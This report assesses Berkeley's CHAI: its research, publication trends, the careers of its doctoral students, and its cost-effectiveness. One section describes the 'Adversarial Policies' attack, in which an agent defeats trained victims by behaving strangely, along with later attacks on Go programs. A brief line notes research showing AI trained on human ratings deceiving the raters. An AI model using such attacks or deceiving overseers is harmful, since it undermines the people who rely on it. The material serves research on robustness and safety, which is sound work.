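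A robot that expects a person to be teaching it can go wrong when the person isn't. If the cook in the example picks ingredients at random, the robot's estimate of four in five is too high. Milli and Dragan studied this kind of mistake in a later paper, *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. Russell concedes that some error in a machine's model of people is more or less inevitable.

In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (2020), Gates, Griffiths and Dragan asked participants to choose drinks for groups of people with different tastes, then worked out which rule best explained the choices. Suppose one drink would give three people 9, 9 and 1 units of enjoyment, and another would give each of them 5. The first has the higher total, 19 against 15, but the second is much better for the person who would get only 1 from the first.

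Maximizing the happiness of the worst-off person explained the participants' choices best, although maximizing total happiness also explained them fairly well. In later experiments with several decisions in a row, participants looked after the worst-off person over the whole sequence instead of treating each step separately. These results describe what people think a helper should do, which doesn't settle what a helper ought to do. But they are useful to an engineer who has to program some rule and would otherwise probably choose to maximize the total.

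Psychology contributed more papers than one would expect from the number of psychology students. Griffiths is an author of 38 of the 183 publications that Russell listed in 2020. But most of those papers study human thinking for its own sake, such as why people rely on mental shortcuts, and would probably have been written without CHAI.

### Beating a robot by lying down

A larger team ran CHAI's best-known experiment. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether an attacker could defeat a well-trained AI system just by behaving strangely in front of it. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image could fool a system that classifies pictures. In most real settings, though, an attacker can't edit what a system sees. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't alter individual pixels in its camera image.

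The team used four two-player games in a physics simulator:

- *You Shall Not Pass*, in which a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker
- *Kick and Defend*, a soccer penalty shootout
- *Sumo Humans*, in which two humanoids try to stay standing longer than each other
- *Sumo Ants*, the same contest between four-legged robots

Other researchers had already trained players for these games by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues used these players as victims and did not train them further, so training an attacker against them was an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing, and had no access to the victim's internal workings. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims had.

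In *You Shall Not Pass*, the attacker learned to collapse on the ground in a contorted position and never stand up. The runner often fell over without being touched. The attacker won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent.

To find out why, the researchers hid the opponent's position from the victim. This is normally a handicap, but it was a nearly perfect defense against the attacker.

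| Blocker in *You Shall Not Pass* | Wins against a normal runner | Wins against a runner that can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% at most |

The attacker therefore won by affecting what the runner saw, not by blocking the runner. Strange behavior alone was not enough, since opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in this game and in both sumo games.

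The attack didn't work everywhere. In *Kick and Defend*, it won more often than normal opponents did against most victims. In *Sumo Humans*, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others it won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponents. It did poorly in *Sumo Ants*. The researchers suggest that an attacker is less able to confuse a victim when its body has fewer joints for the victim to observe, though a comparison of two body types is fairly weak evidence.

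Retraining the victim against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to around 10%, but the victim then played badly against normal opponents. Training against both kinds of opponent avoided most of that damage. A newly trained attacker could still beat either retrained victim at least as often as before, this time by lying down and tripping the runner.

Later work suggests that the problem isn't confined to simulated robots. Gleave and others used the same general method to beat superhuman Go programs. Tseng and colleagues, again including Gleave, tested three defenses for such programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025). Some of the defenses stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

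The 2019 paper had six authors: two doctoral students (Adam Gleave and Michael Dennis), the research engineer Cody Wild, Neel Kant, and the professors Sergey Levine and Stuart Russell. They published no breakdown of who did what. Gleave was the first author and the contact for questions, so he very probably led the project. Wild's authorship suggests that CHAI's engineers did research as well as supporting it. Russell calls Kant a member of CHAI but doesn't give his job.

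According to the acknowledgments, five other CHAI doctoral students gave suggestions or comments, as did the center's other engineer, Steven Wang, and a former intern, Matthew Rahtz.

The experiment also required few resources. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores, and the team could reuse existing victim agents, games and learning software. A university group could do this kind of work in 2019, provided it looked for weaknesses in other people's systems instead of training large ones of its own.

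### Did the work move toward machine learning?

We can use CHAI's publication lists to test roughly whether its research moved from theory toward machine learning experiments. The table below counts a publication as machine learning if CHAI lists it at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the field's three main conferences, including their workshops and papers under review there. The last two columns cover only publications whose first author is on the roster of doctoral students.

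| Period | All publications | Machine learning | Student first author | Machine learning, student first author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2017 | 22 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2018 | 43 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 2019 | 67 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| 2020, to September | 37 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Mid-2020 to end of 2021 | 54 | 28 | 21 | 12 |

The first five rows come from Russell's 2020 list, excluding one paper dated 2012, and the last row comes from his 2022 list. A few papers appear on both lists, usually because a conference accepted them after the first list came out.

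Much of the rise in the share of machine learning publications, from 17% in the first list to 52% in the second, comes from a change in whose work CHAI listed. Griffiths has 38 publications in the first list and none in the second, and Joseph Halpern, the game theorist at Cornell, goes from 27 to one. Neither man published much at machine learning conferences, so leaving out their work raises the share even if nobody changed what they were doing.

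The students' own papers are a fairer comparison. Machine learning papers made up 10 of the 34 in the first list (29%) and 12 of the 21 in the second (57%). The numbers are small, but differences in record-keeping alone are unlikely to explain why the share roughly doubled.

It is less clear whether this was a move away from theory, because the conference where a paper appears is an imperfect guide to its method. The paper that introduced assistance games was theoretical but appeared at NeurIPS. Many early papers outside the machine learning count were experimental. Five of the 11 student papers from 2016 and 2017 were robotics papers by Dorsa Sadigh or Fisac. CHAI's students started out divided between theory and robotics, and by 2021 they were writing mostly for machine learning researchers.

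The later papers look more experimental. They include Sam Toyer's benchmark for imitation learning, Dan Hendrycks's knowledge test for language models, and Dennis's method for automatically generating training environments. Theoretical work continued too, including Emmons's work on games whose players all share the same payoff.

A change in students probably explains much of the shift. Sadigh, Fisac and Hadfield-Menell had finished or were finishing by 2020, and several of the students who replaced them had trained in machine learning. Russell also wanted this audience, and wrote in 2020 that CHAI aimed most of its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences so that safety wouldn't remain the concern of a small and cloistered community.

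Russell reports that CHAI researchers published 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021. His list has 54 entries, not counting translations of his book, but one paper appears twice, and the entries include two doctoral theses and a newspaper article on autonomous weapons. The list also includes work by affiliates, such as two papers from Siddharth Srivastava's group at Arizona State and an article by the author Brian Christian.

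Excluding theses, students on the roster were first author on 19 of the 54 publications. For a group of roughly 25, that is about one first-author paper per student every two years.

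## Where did the doctoral students go?

At least 20 of the doctoral students who joined CHAI by the end of 2021 have since finished or left. In their latest known positions, eight work for frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models), five for AI safety nonprofits, five for universities and two for other firms. Eight of the 20 clearly work on AI safety. Another five either do related work or did safety research as students and took jobs whose content is not on record.

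The 20 include Paria Rashidinejad and Andrea Bajcsy, who very probably belong on the roster. Counting them brings it to 29 students. CHAI still lists eight of the other nine as enrolled, and there is no record of where the ninth, Alex Gunning, went.

Most of the latest positions below come from CHAI's *People* page as of September 2026. The next jobs of Hanlin Zhu and Niklas Lauffer come from BAIR's (2026) list of that year's graduates, and those of Rashidinejad and Bajcsy come from Russell's May 2023 report. A dash means no date is on record, and "same" means no later job is on record.

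| Student | Finished or left | First job | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2017 | Assistant professor, Stanford | Same |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2018 or 2019 | Research scientist, Waymo | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Rohin Shah | 2020 | Research scientist, DeepMind | Same (now Google DeepMind) |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2020 or 2021 | Assistant professor, MIT (perhaps after a year at Facebook) | Same |
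| Thanard Kurutach | 2020 or 2021 | Research scientist, Cruise | Same |
| Vael Gates | 2021 | Postdoc, Stanford | Head of community, FAR.AI |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2021 | Postdoc, Cornell Tech | Chief executive, Hortus AI |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2022 | Director, Center for AI Safety | Same |
| Smitha Milli | 2022 | Postdoc, Cornell Tech | Research scientist, Meta |
| Adam Gleave | By May 2023 | FAR.AI, as co-founder | Same |
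| Andrea Bajcsy | By May 2023 | Professor, Carnegie Mellon | Same |
| Paria Rashidinejad | By May 2023 | Postdoc, Berkeley | Same |
| Lawrence Chan | 2023 | Technical staff, METR | Same |
| Michael Dennis | 2023 | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Same |
| Sam Toyer | 2024 | Technical staff, OpenAI | Same |
| Olivia Watkins | 2024 | Technical staff, OpenAI | Same |
| Scott Emmons | — | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Same |
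| Daniel Filan | — | Research manager, MATS | Same |
| Niklas Lauffer | 2026 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Same |
| Hanlin Zhu | 2026 | Technical staff, OpenAI | Same |

### The seven who left by 2021

Sadigh and Fisac left before mid-2020. Five more students finished between then and the end of 2021. Russell counts six in his April 2022 report because he includes the postdoc Karthika Mohan, though he writes a few pages later that she had "finished her postdoc". The mistake may come from CHAI's September 2021 announcement, in which it congratulated Mohan, two students and two engineers together as "alumni".

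The mistake makes CHAI look better at producing professors than it was. Excluding Mohan lowers the number who had become professors from two of six to one of five (Hadfield-Menell).

Russell's reports also leave out two graduates, Milli and Hendrycks, who both finished in 2022 by CHAI's dates. They may have finished between January and April, which neither report covers. The April 2022 report covers the period to the end of 2021, and the next one, which names four more graduates (Gleave, Dennis, Rashidinejad and Bajcsy), starts in May 2022. Russell's figures add up to ten graduates from mid-2020 to April 2023. Removing Mohan and adding Milli and Hendrycks gives 11.

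Sadigh went to Stanford, where by 2020 she co-directed an AI safety center. Russell classed 33 of the 44 papers she had written since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's goals, a larger share than Fisac's 12 of 21. In one of the 33, Sadigh and her colleagues studied how robots can predict the choices of people who misjudge risk. A robot that expects people always to choose the option with the best average result will be wrong about someone who gives too much weight to a small chance of disaster. They gave the robot a model from behavioral economics that accounts for this tendency, and their user studies suggested that the model predicted people's choices better.

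Fisac spent a year at Waymo, the self-driving car company, before he became a professor at Princeton. His start date at Princeton is unclear. Russell wrote in September 2020 that Fisac had already begun, but in his 2022 report he gave the date as July 2021.

Hadfield-Menell also planned a year in industry, as a research scientist at Facebook, and joined MIT in July 2021. As far as Russell knew, he was the first professor hired by a major university after a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI. If so, it was a good sign for students who wanted to work on safety and stay in academia. At MIT he advised Julian Yocum, who then began a doctorate at CHAI in 2024.

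Shah joined DeepMind's technical safety team for artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Kurutach wrote a thesis on machines that learn models of their surroundings and use those models to plan, then went to Cruise, another self-driving car company.

Gilbert and Gates took postdocs on subjects fairly far from machine learning. Gilbert joined Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative, and Gates planned an ethnography of AI researchers at Stanford. Gates later became head of community at FAR.AI, which fits that plan fairly well, since both involve knowing what researchers think and bringing them together.

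### The 13 who left later

Google DeepMind and OpenAI hired six of the 13 students who left after 2021. Toyer is on OpenAI's model safety team. CHAI doesn't name Watkins's team at OpenAI or those of Dennis and Emmons at Google DeepMind. Emmons researched safety as a student and helped show, for example, how training an AI system on people's ratings can lead it to deceive them when it sees more than they do.

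Lauffer and Zhu arrived and graduated in the same years, but they left for different kinds of work. BAIR says Lauffer's research focuses on AI safety and reinforcement learning, including the risks that arise when several language-model agents interact. Zhu came to Berkeley interested in the theory of reinforcement learning and by graduation was studying how to improve the reasoning of large language models, which is useful to OpenAI whether or not it makes the models safer.

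Chan began working for safety organizations before he finished his doctorate. At Redwood Research, a nonprofit, he worked on adversarial training (hardening a model by training it on attacks) and on interpreting neural networks. In January 2023 he was at METR, which tests what large language models can do. CHAI lists him as a student until 2023, but its biography of him describes him as pursuing the doctorate while at METR. Someone in his position gives up little by leaving without the degree, because the nonprofit that already employs him evidently doesn't require it.

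Filan is a research manager at MATS, a program in which experienced researchers mentor people entering AI safety. Its fellowships include funding and office space in Berkeley, so he has stayed close to the center.

Milli went from Berkeley to a postdoc at Cornell Tech, where Open Philanthropy, CHAI's main donor, continued to support her with an early-career grant. She then joined the AI and society group at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, where she studies systems such as Twitter's ranking algorithm and how to give them objectives that serve people better.

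Bajcsy became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Rashidinejad stayed at Berkeley as a postdoc.

### What former students founded

Gleave co-founded FAR.AI around the time he finished his doctorate. In 2023 Russell described it as a new research company focused on AI safety, though it is a nonprofit. Gleave could continue research there that he had started as a student. The paper on beating superhuman Go programs has 11 authors, and four of them (Gleave, Dennis, Sergey Levine and Russell) had also written the 2019 paper on beating simulated robots. Russell counted the Go paper among CHAI's own publications for that year, so the two organizations were not clearly separate at first.

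Hendrycks went straight from his doctorate to the Center for AI Safety, which he co-founded and directs. Much of his research at Berkeley was about measurement, including how well image classifiers work on unfamiliar pictures and how well language models answer moral questions. The center also does research, but it is best known for a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

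Gilbert runs a company, Hortus AI. As a student he argued, with Roel Dobbe and Yonatan Mintz, that people should develop advanced AI systems democratically, so that those affected can hold the developers to account. He later co-wrote an article arguing that content moderation alone won't repair the harm done by social media. Both arguments are reasonable foundations for a company concerned with AI and the public, but too little is on record about Hortus AI to say whether it is such a company.

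Two students had started smaller ventures while still at Berkeley. Shah founded the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of research. By September 2020 it had more than 1,700 subscribers, an edition in Mandarin and a team of 12, who had summarized almost 1,500 papers. In December 2020 Filan launched a podcast, *AXRP*, in which he interviews researchers about a paper and how it might reduce the risk of catastrophe. His first three guests were Andrew Critch, Shah and Gleave, all from CHAI.

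A newsletter or podcast needs very little money, and doctoral students have unusual freedom over how they spend their week. A new employee at a company would have had more trouble finding time for one.

### Universities first, then companies and nonprofits

Of the 16 former students whom CHAI lists with new jobs, three went to universities, six to frontier companies, five to safety nonprofits and two to other firms. Adding Zhu, Lauffer, Bajcsy and Rashidinejad raises the number at universities to five and at frontier companies to eight.

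| Sector | First job, left by 2021 | First job, left later | Latest position, all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 4 | 3 | 5 (25%) |
| Frontier AI companies | 1 | 6 | 8 (40%) |
| AI safety nonprofits | 0 | 4 | 5 (25%) |
| Other firms | 2 | 0 | 2 (10%) |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 20 |

The table lists MIT as Hadfield-Menell's first job. If he did spend a year at Facebook first, he would move from the universities category to the frontier companies category among the early leavers.

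Four of the seven early leavers went first to a university, compared with three of the 13 later ones. Ten of those 13 joined a frontier company or a safety nonprofit. With groups this small, the difference could be partly luck, but there are good reasons to expect it.

Most obviously, the jobs changed. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety did not yet exist in 2020. Companies also wanted more people, and Russell wrote that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had "set off a competitive sprint" among them. A student who finished in 2024 with a thesis on training machines from human feedback had skills that OpenAI needed immediately.

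The students' fields also changed. Three of the four who became professors (Sadigh, Fisac and Bajcsy) are roboticists, while most of CHAI's later students were not. Robotics was a well-established academic field with regular openings, so a roboticist interested in safety could apply for an ordinary professorship. Hadfield-Menell is the only one of the four who became a professor mainly through work on assistance games and alignment.

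No one in the table has gone from a postdoc to a professorship. Milli, Gates and Gilbert left academia after their postdocs, one for a frontier company, one for a nonprofit and one for another firm. Rashidinejad has no later job on record. Fisac is the only person known to have moved from a company to a university.

Among the frontier companies, Google DeepMind employs four of the former students, OpenAI three and Meta one. None of the 20 is known to work at Anthropic, which is surprising because the company emphasizes its concern for safety when recruiting. Some of the students with no known job may have gone there.

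BAIR's class of 2026 gives a rough idea of where Berkeley's AI students go in general. BAIR lists 37 graduates, and 20 name the organization they are joining. Four, including Zhu and Lauffer, are going to frontier companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI). Five are going to universities, including one who also has a job at Amazon. Most of the rest are joining startups and companies in robotics, self-driving cars or chips.

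None of those 20 graduates is going to a safety nonprofit. Four of CHAI's 20 former students took their first job at one, and a fifth moved to one later. The comparison is rough, because most of CHAI's students graduated in other years and 17 of the BAIR graduates named no organization. Still, CHAI's students were much more likely than the BAIR graduates in the same building to end up at a safety nonprofit.

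### How many work on safety?

Someone's employer does not reliably indicate whether they work on safety. A researcher at OpenAI may test models for dangerous behavior or make them better at mathematics, and a professor may do both kinds of work.

In the table below, someone counts as clearly working on safety if their employer or team exists for that purpose, or if they have built an academic career on it. The middle column covers people whose work is close to safety and people who studied safety at Berkeley but whose current duties are not on record.

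| Sector | Clearly safety | Close or probable | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | Hadfield-Menell | Fisac, Sadigh | Bajcsy, Rashidinejad |
| Frontier AI companies | Shah, Toyer | Emmons, Lauffer, Milli | Dennis, Watkins, Zhu |
| AI safety nonprofits | Chan, Filan, Gates, Gleave, Hendrycks | — | — |
| Other firms | — | — | Gilbert, Kurutach |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Eight of the 20 work on safety by the strict standard, and 13 do if the middle column is included. Sadigh and Fisac are counted because they want robots to be safe around people, a goal that overlaps with CHAI's concerns but also includes preventing a delivery drone from hitting someone. A definition of AI safety limited to the risks from very advanced systems would exclude them, and probably Milli too.

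The figure also depends on whether safety work has to be research. Of the eight people in the first column, Filan manages researchers and Gates runs a community. The other six are listed for doing research or leading an organization that does it, and counting only them would lower the figure to 30%.

Some of the seven in the last column may belong further left. Watkins was interested in better ways for people to supervise machines, and a company could easily have put her on a safety team that CHAI doesn't mention. Dennis's method of generating training environments is meant partly to give guarantees about how a machine will behave in new ones, but it also makes machines more capable. Researchers disagree about whether that counts as safety.

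Only two of the eight people at frontier companies clearly work on safety, compared with all five at nonprofits. This is partly because everyone employed by a safety nonprofit was counted as working on safety, while working at a company was not enough to count. Of the 20 people, 13 are at frontier companies or nonprofits, but it would be a mistake to call them all "people in AI safety" because only seven are clear cases.

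### Old entries and missing people

CHAI's records are reliable enough to show where most people went, but they are out of date. In September 2026 CHAI still listed Zhu and Lauffer as students, three months after BAIR announced their next jobs. Milli and Gilbert each appear twice on the same page, once as a postdoc at Cornell Tech and once in their later jobs. Shah's biography lists a little over 600 subscribers for his newsletter, about a third of its 2020 total.

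Of the current employers listed, Kurutach's is the most likely to be wrong. General Motors, which owned Cruise, announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the company's robotaxis, so he may well have moved since. If he went to a frontier company, that sector would grow from eight people to nine, or from 40% to 45%.

An outdated entry matters less when the person has only been promoted. CHAI still lists Sadigh as an assistant professor nine years after her doctorate, but even if she has since been promoted at Stanford, the count would be the same.

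Eight people are still listed as students, but seven of them (Fickinger, Freedman, Carroll, Laidlaw, Li Dayan, Lin and Liu) had started at least six years before fall 2026, and six years is the upper end of Berkeley's normal range. Only Anand Siththaranjan, who began in 2021, was still within the usual time. CHAI describes him as a second-year student, so nobody has updated his biography since about 2023.

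Some of the seven may still be enrolled, since Dennis took about seven years and Hadfield-Menell's thesis appeared eight years after he started. But it is unlikely that all seven are. None is on BAIR's list of 2026 graduates, so any who have left either did so in another year or are missing from that list too.

Including Gunning, nine of the 29 students have no known destination. The share who went to frontier companies is therefore between 28%, if none of the nine did, and 59% (17 of 29), if all of them did. The range is the same for the share clearly working on safety, which is also eight of the 20 students whose destinations are known. For safety nonprofits, the range is 17% to 48%.

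The true figures are probably not near either extreme. Seven of the 13 students who left after 2021 are now at frontier companies. If the eight listed students join such companies at the same rate, about four will do so, and the companies' share will be 12 of 28, or 43%, close to today's 40%.

The share working on safety is more likely to be too high than too low. CHAI keeps entries for former students with jobs it can be proud of, but Gunning has disappeared from its lists. Someone who left without a degree to write software for a bank could easily be missing too. The roster may still lack up to three such people, who are less likely than the others to be working on AI safety.

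## Did CHAI create safety researchers or gather them?

Eight of the 20 former students with known jobs clearly work on AI safety, but some of them would have done so without CHAI. When Open Philanthropy made the founding grant, it hoped that more researchers would end up working on safety "than otherwise would have". It also expected the center to help people already committed to safety by giving them more time for it and improving their research.

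Students who came to Berkeley for another subject and left working on safety are evidence that CHAI created safety researchers. Those who arrived already committed to safety are at most evidence that CHAI gathered them, and only if it gave them something they couldn't easily have found elsewhere, such as an adviser who would supervise the subject.

### What would have happened without the center?

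CHAI's effect on a student is how much it changed the probability that the student would work on safety. Suppose it raised that probability from 80% to 90% for a student already committed to safety, and from 5% to 50% for a student of programming languages. CHAI's effect on the second student would be 4.5 times as large, even though the first would be more likely to appear in a count of successes.

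CHAI's former students have gone to safety nonprofits much more often than other Berkeley AI graduates, but this would also happen if applicants who cared about safety chose CHAI's professors. Nobody can observe what a student would have done without CHAI. The closest thing to an experiment would be to follow applicants who mentioned CHAI and compare those Berkeley narrowly admitted with those it narrowly rejected. With fewer than four new students a year, that would take a long time to give a clear answer.

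Without CHAI, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan would still have been at Berkeley, and Russell had about $1.37 million in other funding for the five years of the founding grant. At the cost per student in the offer letter, that would have paid for three or four students at a time. He had already committed most of it, so even this small group might have had little room for newcomers.

The founding grant very probably created the center. Open Philanthropy had talked to Russell several times about supporting his work, but they began discussing a new center in concrete terms only after Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority for 2016. Russell wasn't going to announce a center without a large grant, and there was no other obvious big donor. It is much harder to show that the center changed people's careers.

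### Students who changed direction at Berkeley

Rohin Shah is the best evidence that CHAI created safety researchers. He had spent three years on program synthesis when he moved to the center, and his interests included complexity theory, algorithms and security, any of which could have led to an ordinary academic career. But CHAI says he joined after he became convinced that safe AI was important, so the center may not have persuaded him.

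CHAI clearly gave him professors who would supervise a thesis on the subject. This is close to Open Philanthropy's prediction that the center would help researchers who were already curious about safety.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell also turned to safety at Berkeley, but too early for the center to have been the cause. Founders Pledge dates his first paper on assistance games, written with his advisers, to June 2016, two months before CHAI opened. Jaime Fernández Fisac and Smitha Milli became interested in safety through the course that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016, also before CHAI opened. Their three cases are evidence of what a few professors can do with a course and some research time, but only indirect evidence of the grant's effect.

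Fisac's interest seems to have lasted. According to CHAI, he hopes that making robots safe around people in the short term will provide insights into the longer-term problem of AI safety. He might have reached that view without the center's seminar, but he attended it regularly, and most roboticists who work on collision avoidance have no particular reason to connect their work to AI safety.

Michael Dennis's case is harder to interpret. He worked in theoretical computer science before he joined CHAI, and there is no record of why he changed fields. He may have wanted to make AI safer, or he may have been drawn to machine learning, as many theorists were in those years.

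Some people worked closely with CHAI's professors and then moved on to other subjects. George Matheos, who was advised by Russell as an undergraduate, left for a doctorate at MIT. CHAI describes his research there as developing algorithms for probabilistic inference and studying how mammalian brains might do similar calculations. Thanard Kurutach, whose two doctoral advisers included Russell, joined a self-driving car company.

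### Students who had already decided

Daniel Filan, Rachel Freedman and Niklas Lauffer were interested in AI safety or close to it before they arrived at Berkeley. Filan had worked on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals, Freedman had helped run a society on existential risk, and Lauffer listed safety among his subjects before his first term. If Berkeley had turned them down, they would probably have looked for similar work elsewhere.

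Some of CHAI's other recruits were also interested in AI safety before they arrived. The engineer Steven Wang became interested through a career guide from 80,000 Hours, and Beth Barnes had cofounded a student group on the long-term future before her internship. CHAI found many of its interns by word of mouth, which mostly reaches people who already know someone in the field.

CHAI did try to reach a wider group. From 2019 to 2021 it employed Caroline Jeanmaire to manage its outside partnerships, with a focus on building a research community around AI safety. Attendance at its annual workshop also grew, from 85 in 2019 to 150 in 2020 (both figures are from Founders Pledge). But a workshop on AI safety is likely to attract people already interested in it, and the 2020 workshop was unusually easy to attend because the pandemic had moved it online.

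Gathering committed people can still be valuable. In 2016, when Andrew Critch was urging students to go to Berkeley, he recalled that tenured professors willing to supervise alignment research had recently been hard to find. Without such an adviser, a committed student might have written a thesis on something else and never returned to safety.

By the end of 2021, the same student could also have considered Anthropic, Redwood Research or the Alignment Research Center, so CHAI probably made more difference to a committed student who arrived in 2017 than to one who arrived in 2021.

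### Sorting the cases

| What is on record | Students | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Turned to the subject at Berkeley before CHAI opened | Fisac, Hadfield-Menell, Milli | 3 |
| Changed subject at Berkeley after CHAI opened | Dennis, Shah | 2 |
| Interested in safety or close to it before arriving | Filan, Freedman, Lauffer | 3 |
| Too little to tell | Everyone else on the roster | 21 |

Twenty-one of the 29 students are in the last row. CHAI's biographies usually describe a person's research but seldom explain why the person chose it. For some of the 21, the evidence could support either answer. Micah Carroll, for example, worked with CHAI before his doctorate, but he could have become interested in safety there or gone there because he already was.

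The last row also includes Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, who each co-founded a safety nonprofit. They have probably had more influence on the field than most of the students in the other rows, so the answer depends heavily on two people whose reasons for coming to CHAI are unclear.

The five who changed direction had all begun their doctorates by 2017, while Freedman began in 2019 and Lauffer in 2021. This is consistent with CHAI shifting from creating safety researchers to gathering them as it became better known. Once applicants were mentioning the center in their statements, Berkeley could choose among people who had already decided to work on safety. But eight cases are too few to be confident about a trend.

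Of the eight former students who clearly work on safety, Hadfield-Menell and Shah turned to it at Berkeley and Filan was already committed to it. The other five (Lawrence Chan, Vael Gates, Gleave, Hendrycks and Sam Toyer) can't be classified. If Berkeley gets either full credit or none for each person, it added between two and seven safety researchers.

The founding grant alone comes to about $2.8 million per added researcher if CHAI added two, and about $800,000 if it added seven. Both figures are crude, because they divide the whole grant among these few people and leave out the value of the papers, the interns and the help Filan received. They also count Hadfield-Menell as a result of the grant, although he changed direction before it could have affected him. Still, the difference between the two figures shows why it matters whether CHAI created researchers or gathered them.

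### What outside reviewers thought

Founders Pledge recommended CHAI and three other organizations in a report on safeguarding the long-term future, according to the EA Forum entry on the center. Founders Pledge cited Open Philanthropy's high opinion of CHAI, the quantity and quality of CHAI's research, the center's work to build the field, and Russell's influence on policy and public opinion.

Founders Pledge deferred to Daniel Dewey, who saw "some evidence" that CHAI was helping the field grow. It cites a 2017 list of suggestions for donors by Open Philanthropy's staff. CHAI was then little more than a year old, and Open Philanthropy was its main funder. Founders Pledge is open about relying on Open Philanthropy and discloses that it had received several unrelated grants from them.

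It also cites former students' jobs at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. These match the jobs of Dorsa Sadigh, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell and Shah, who all started at Berkeley before CHAI existed. Their jobs are good evidence that CHAI's professors trained strong researchers, but can't show that the center attracted any.

Founders Pledge also overstates what the research showed. It credits CHAI with proving that assistance games lead to AI systems "necessarily deferential to humans", but the off-switch game supports that only under certain conditions.

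Townsend (2021), in *Research notes for “Beneficial artificial intelligence”*, was more cautious. He wrote for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more to effective charities, and relied mainly on Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. The three groups' opinions are therefore not independent, and a donor encouraged by all three would have learned little more than from Open Philanthropy alone.

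Townsend was unsure whether more donations to CHAI would reduce the risk from AI, because the problem might be too hard to make progress on and it was unclear how much a lack of money was holding the center back. His doubt about money was justified. CHAI spent about $1.25 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept its costs down, and had around $11 million in cash and pledges, enough for about six years at the $1.75 million it planned to spend in 2022. The center couldn't take many more students without a new adviser, and another donation would not have produced one.

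By 2024 at least one donor preferred other kinds of work. *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, a review of AI safety groups, lists CHAI among those its author would fund only with a lot more money to give, and perhaps only after groups working on other causes. The author's five favorites included PauseAI US and the Center for AI Policy, which both try to influence what governments do. CHAI could rank low for a new donation and still have used earlier ones well, especially since it already had years of funding.

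### Is a doctorate too slow?

A student who starts in fall 2027 would finish in 2033 on Berkeley's usual schedule. If dangerous AI systems arrive soon, that is a long time to spend in training.

However, doctoral students do research throughout their training. Gleave and his colleagues published their attack on simulated robots about two years after he started, and Shah's newsletter was serving the whole field before he graduated. The time lost is therefore much less than five and a half years, and consists mostly of courses, teaching and examinations, plus the extra time spent learning things that a job would have taught faster.

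A doctorate also prepares people to choose research problems and supervise others, and several of CHAI's graduates now do so. Gleave and Hendrycks run research organizations, and Hadfield-Menell has advised students at MIT, including one who went on to a doctorate at CHAI. By training other researchers, graduates can eventually make up for the years their own training took.

It is less clear that they needed the degree. Chan was working for safety nonprofits before he finished, and people who start organizations may be unusually capable to begin with. Universities require professors to have a doctorate. For the others, its main benefit may have been several years to work on a subject that few employers would then have paid for.

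### Does it matter that graduates join AI companies?

Eight of the 20 former students now work for frontier companies, so a donor who paid for their training might feel that it had subsidized Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One reply is that these companies build the systems, so they need people to make them safe. Shah and Toyer clearly work on safety. So does Alex Turner, a former research fellow, who according to CHAI is on a Google DeepMind team that studies how to align more capable systems.

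This reply is weaker for someone like Hanlin Zhu, whose research on reasoning could make models more capable without making them safer. If faster progress increases the danger, some graduates could set back AI safety, the cause their funders meant to support.

Even when a graduate takes a safety post at a company, the gain is only the difference between the graduate and the next-best candidate, whom the company would probably have hired instead. That difference was presumably larger in 2020, when Shah was hired and few people had written a thesis on alignment, than it is for the same kind of post today.

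### Did academic publishing distort the research?

Doctoral students need publications, and reviewers at the main conferences reward clear results on familiar kinds of problems. A student therefore has reason to avoid questions that are important but vague, or that concern systems nobody has built yet. Consistent with this, CHAI's publication lists include plenty of respectable work only loosely connected to the risks of advanced AI, though much of it came from professors who would have done it anyway.

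Publishing also helped make AI safety respectable. Founders Pledge thought CHAI's academic standing was especially valuable because the subject was controversial, and it counted three of the center's NeurIPS papers among the safety papers best received by machine learning researchers. A student elsewhere who wanted to work on safety could show these papers to an adviser, and if that persuaded the adviser, CHAI helped create a safety researcher who isn't on any of its lists.

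The benefit is plausible but hard to measure. A reviewer can accept a paper on assistance games as a good contribution to robotics without caring about its wider purpose. Hadfield-Menell's job at MIT is better evidence, because his job talk was about the risks of misaligned AI, so the department knew what he intended to work on when it hired him.

### Would short programs have done better?

A short program gives people a mentor and a research project for a few months. MATS, where Filan works, is one example, and CHAI's small internship program was another. The internships make a convenient comparison because they drew on the same center and many of the same people.

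| | CHAI internship | Berkeley doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | About 12 weeks | 5.5 to 6 years |
| Approximate cost | $36,000 | $416,000 |
| Who usually supervises | A doctoral student or postdoc | A professor |
| Common next step | More study or a first research job | A research job |

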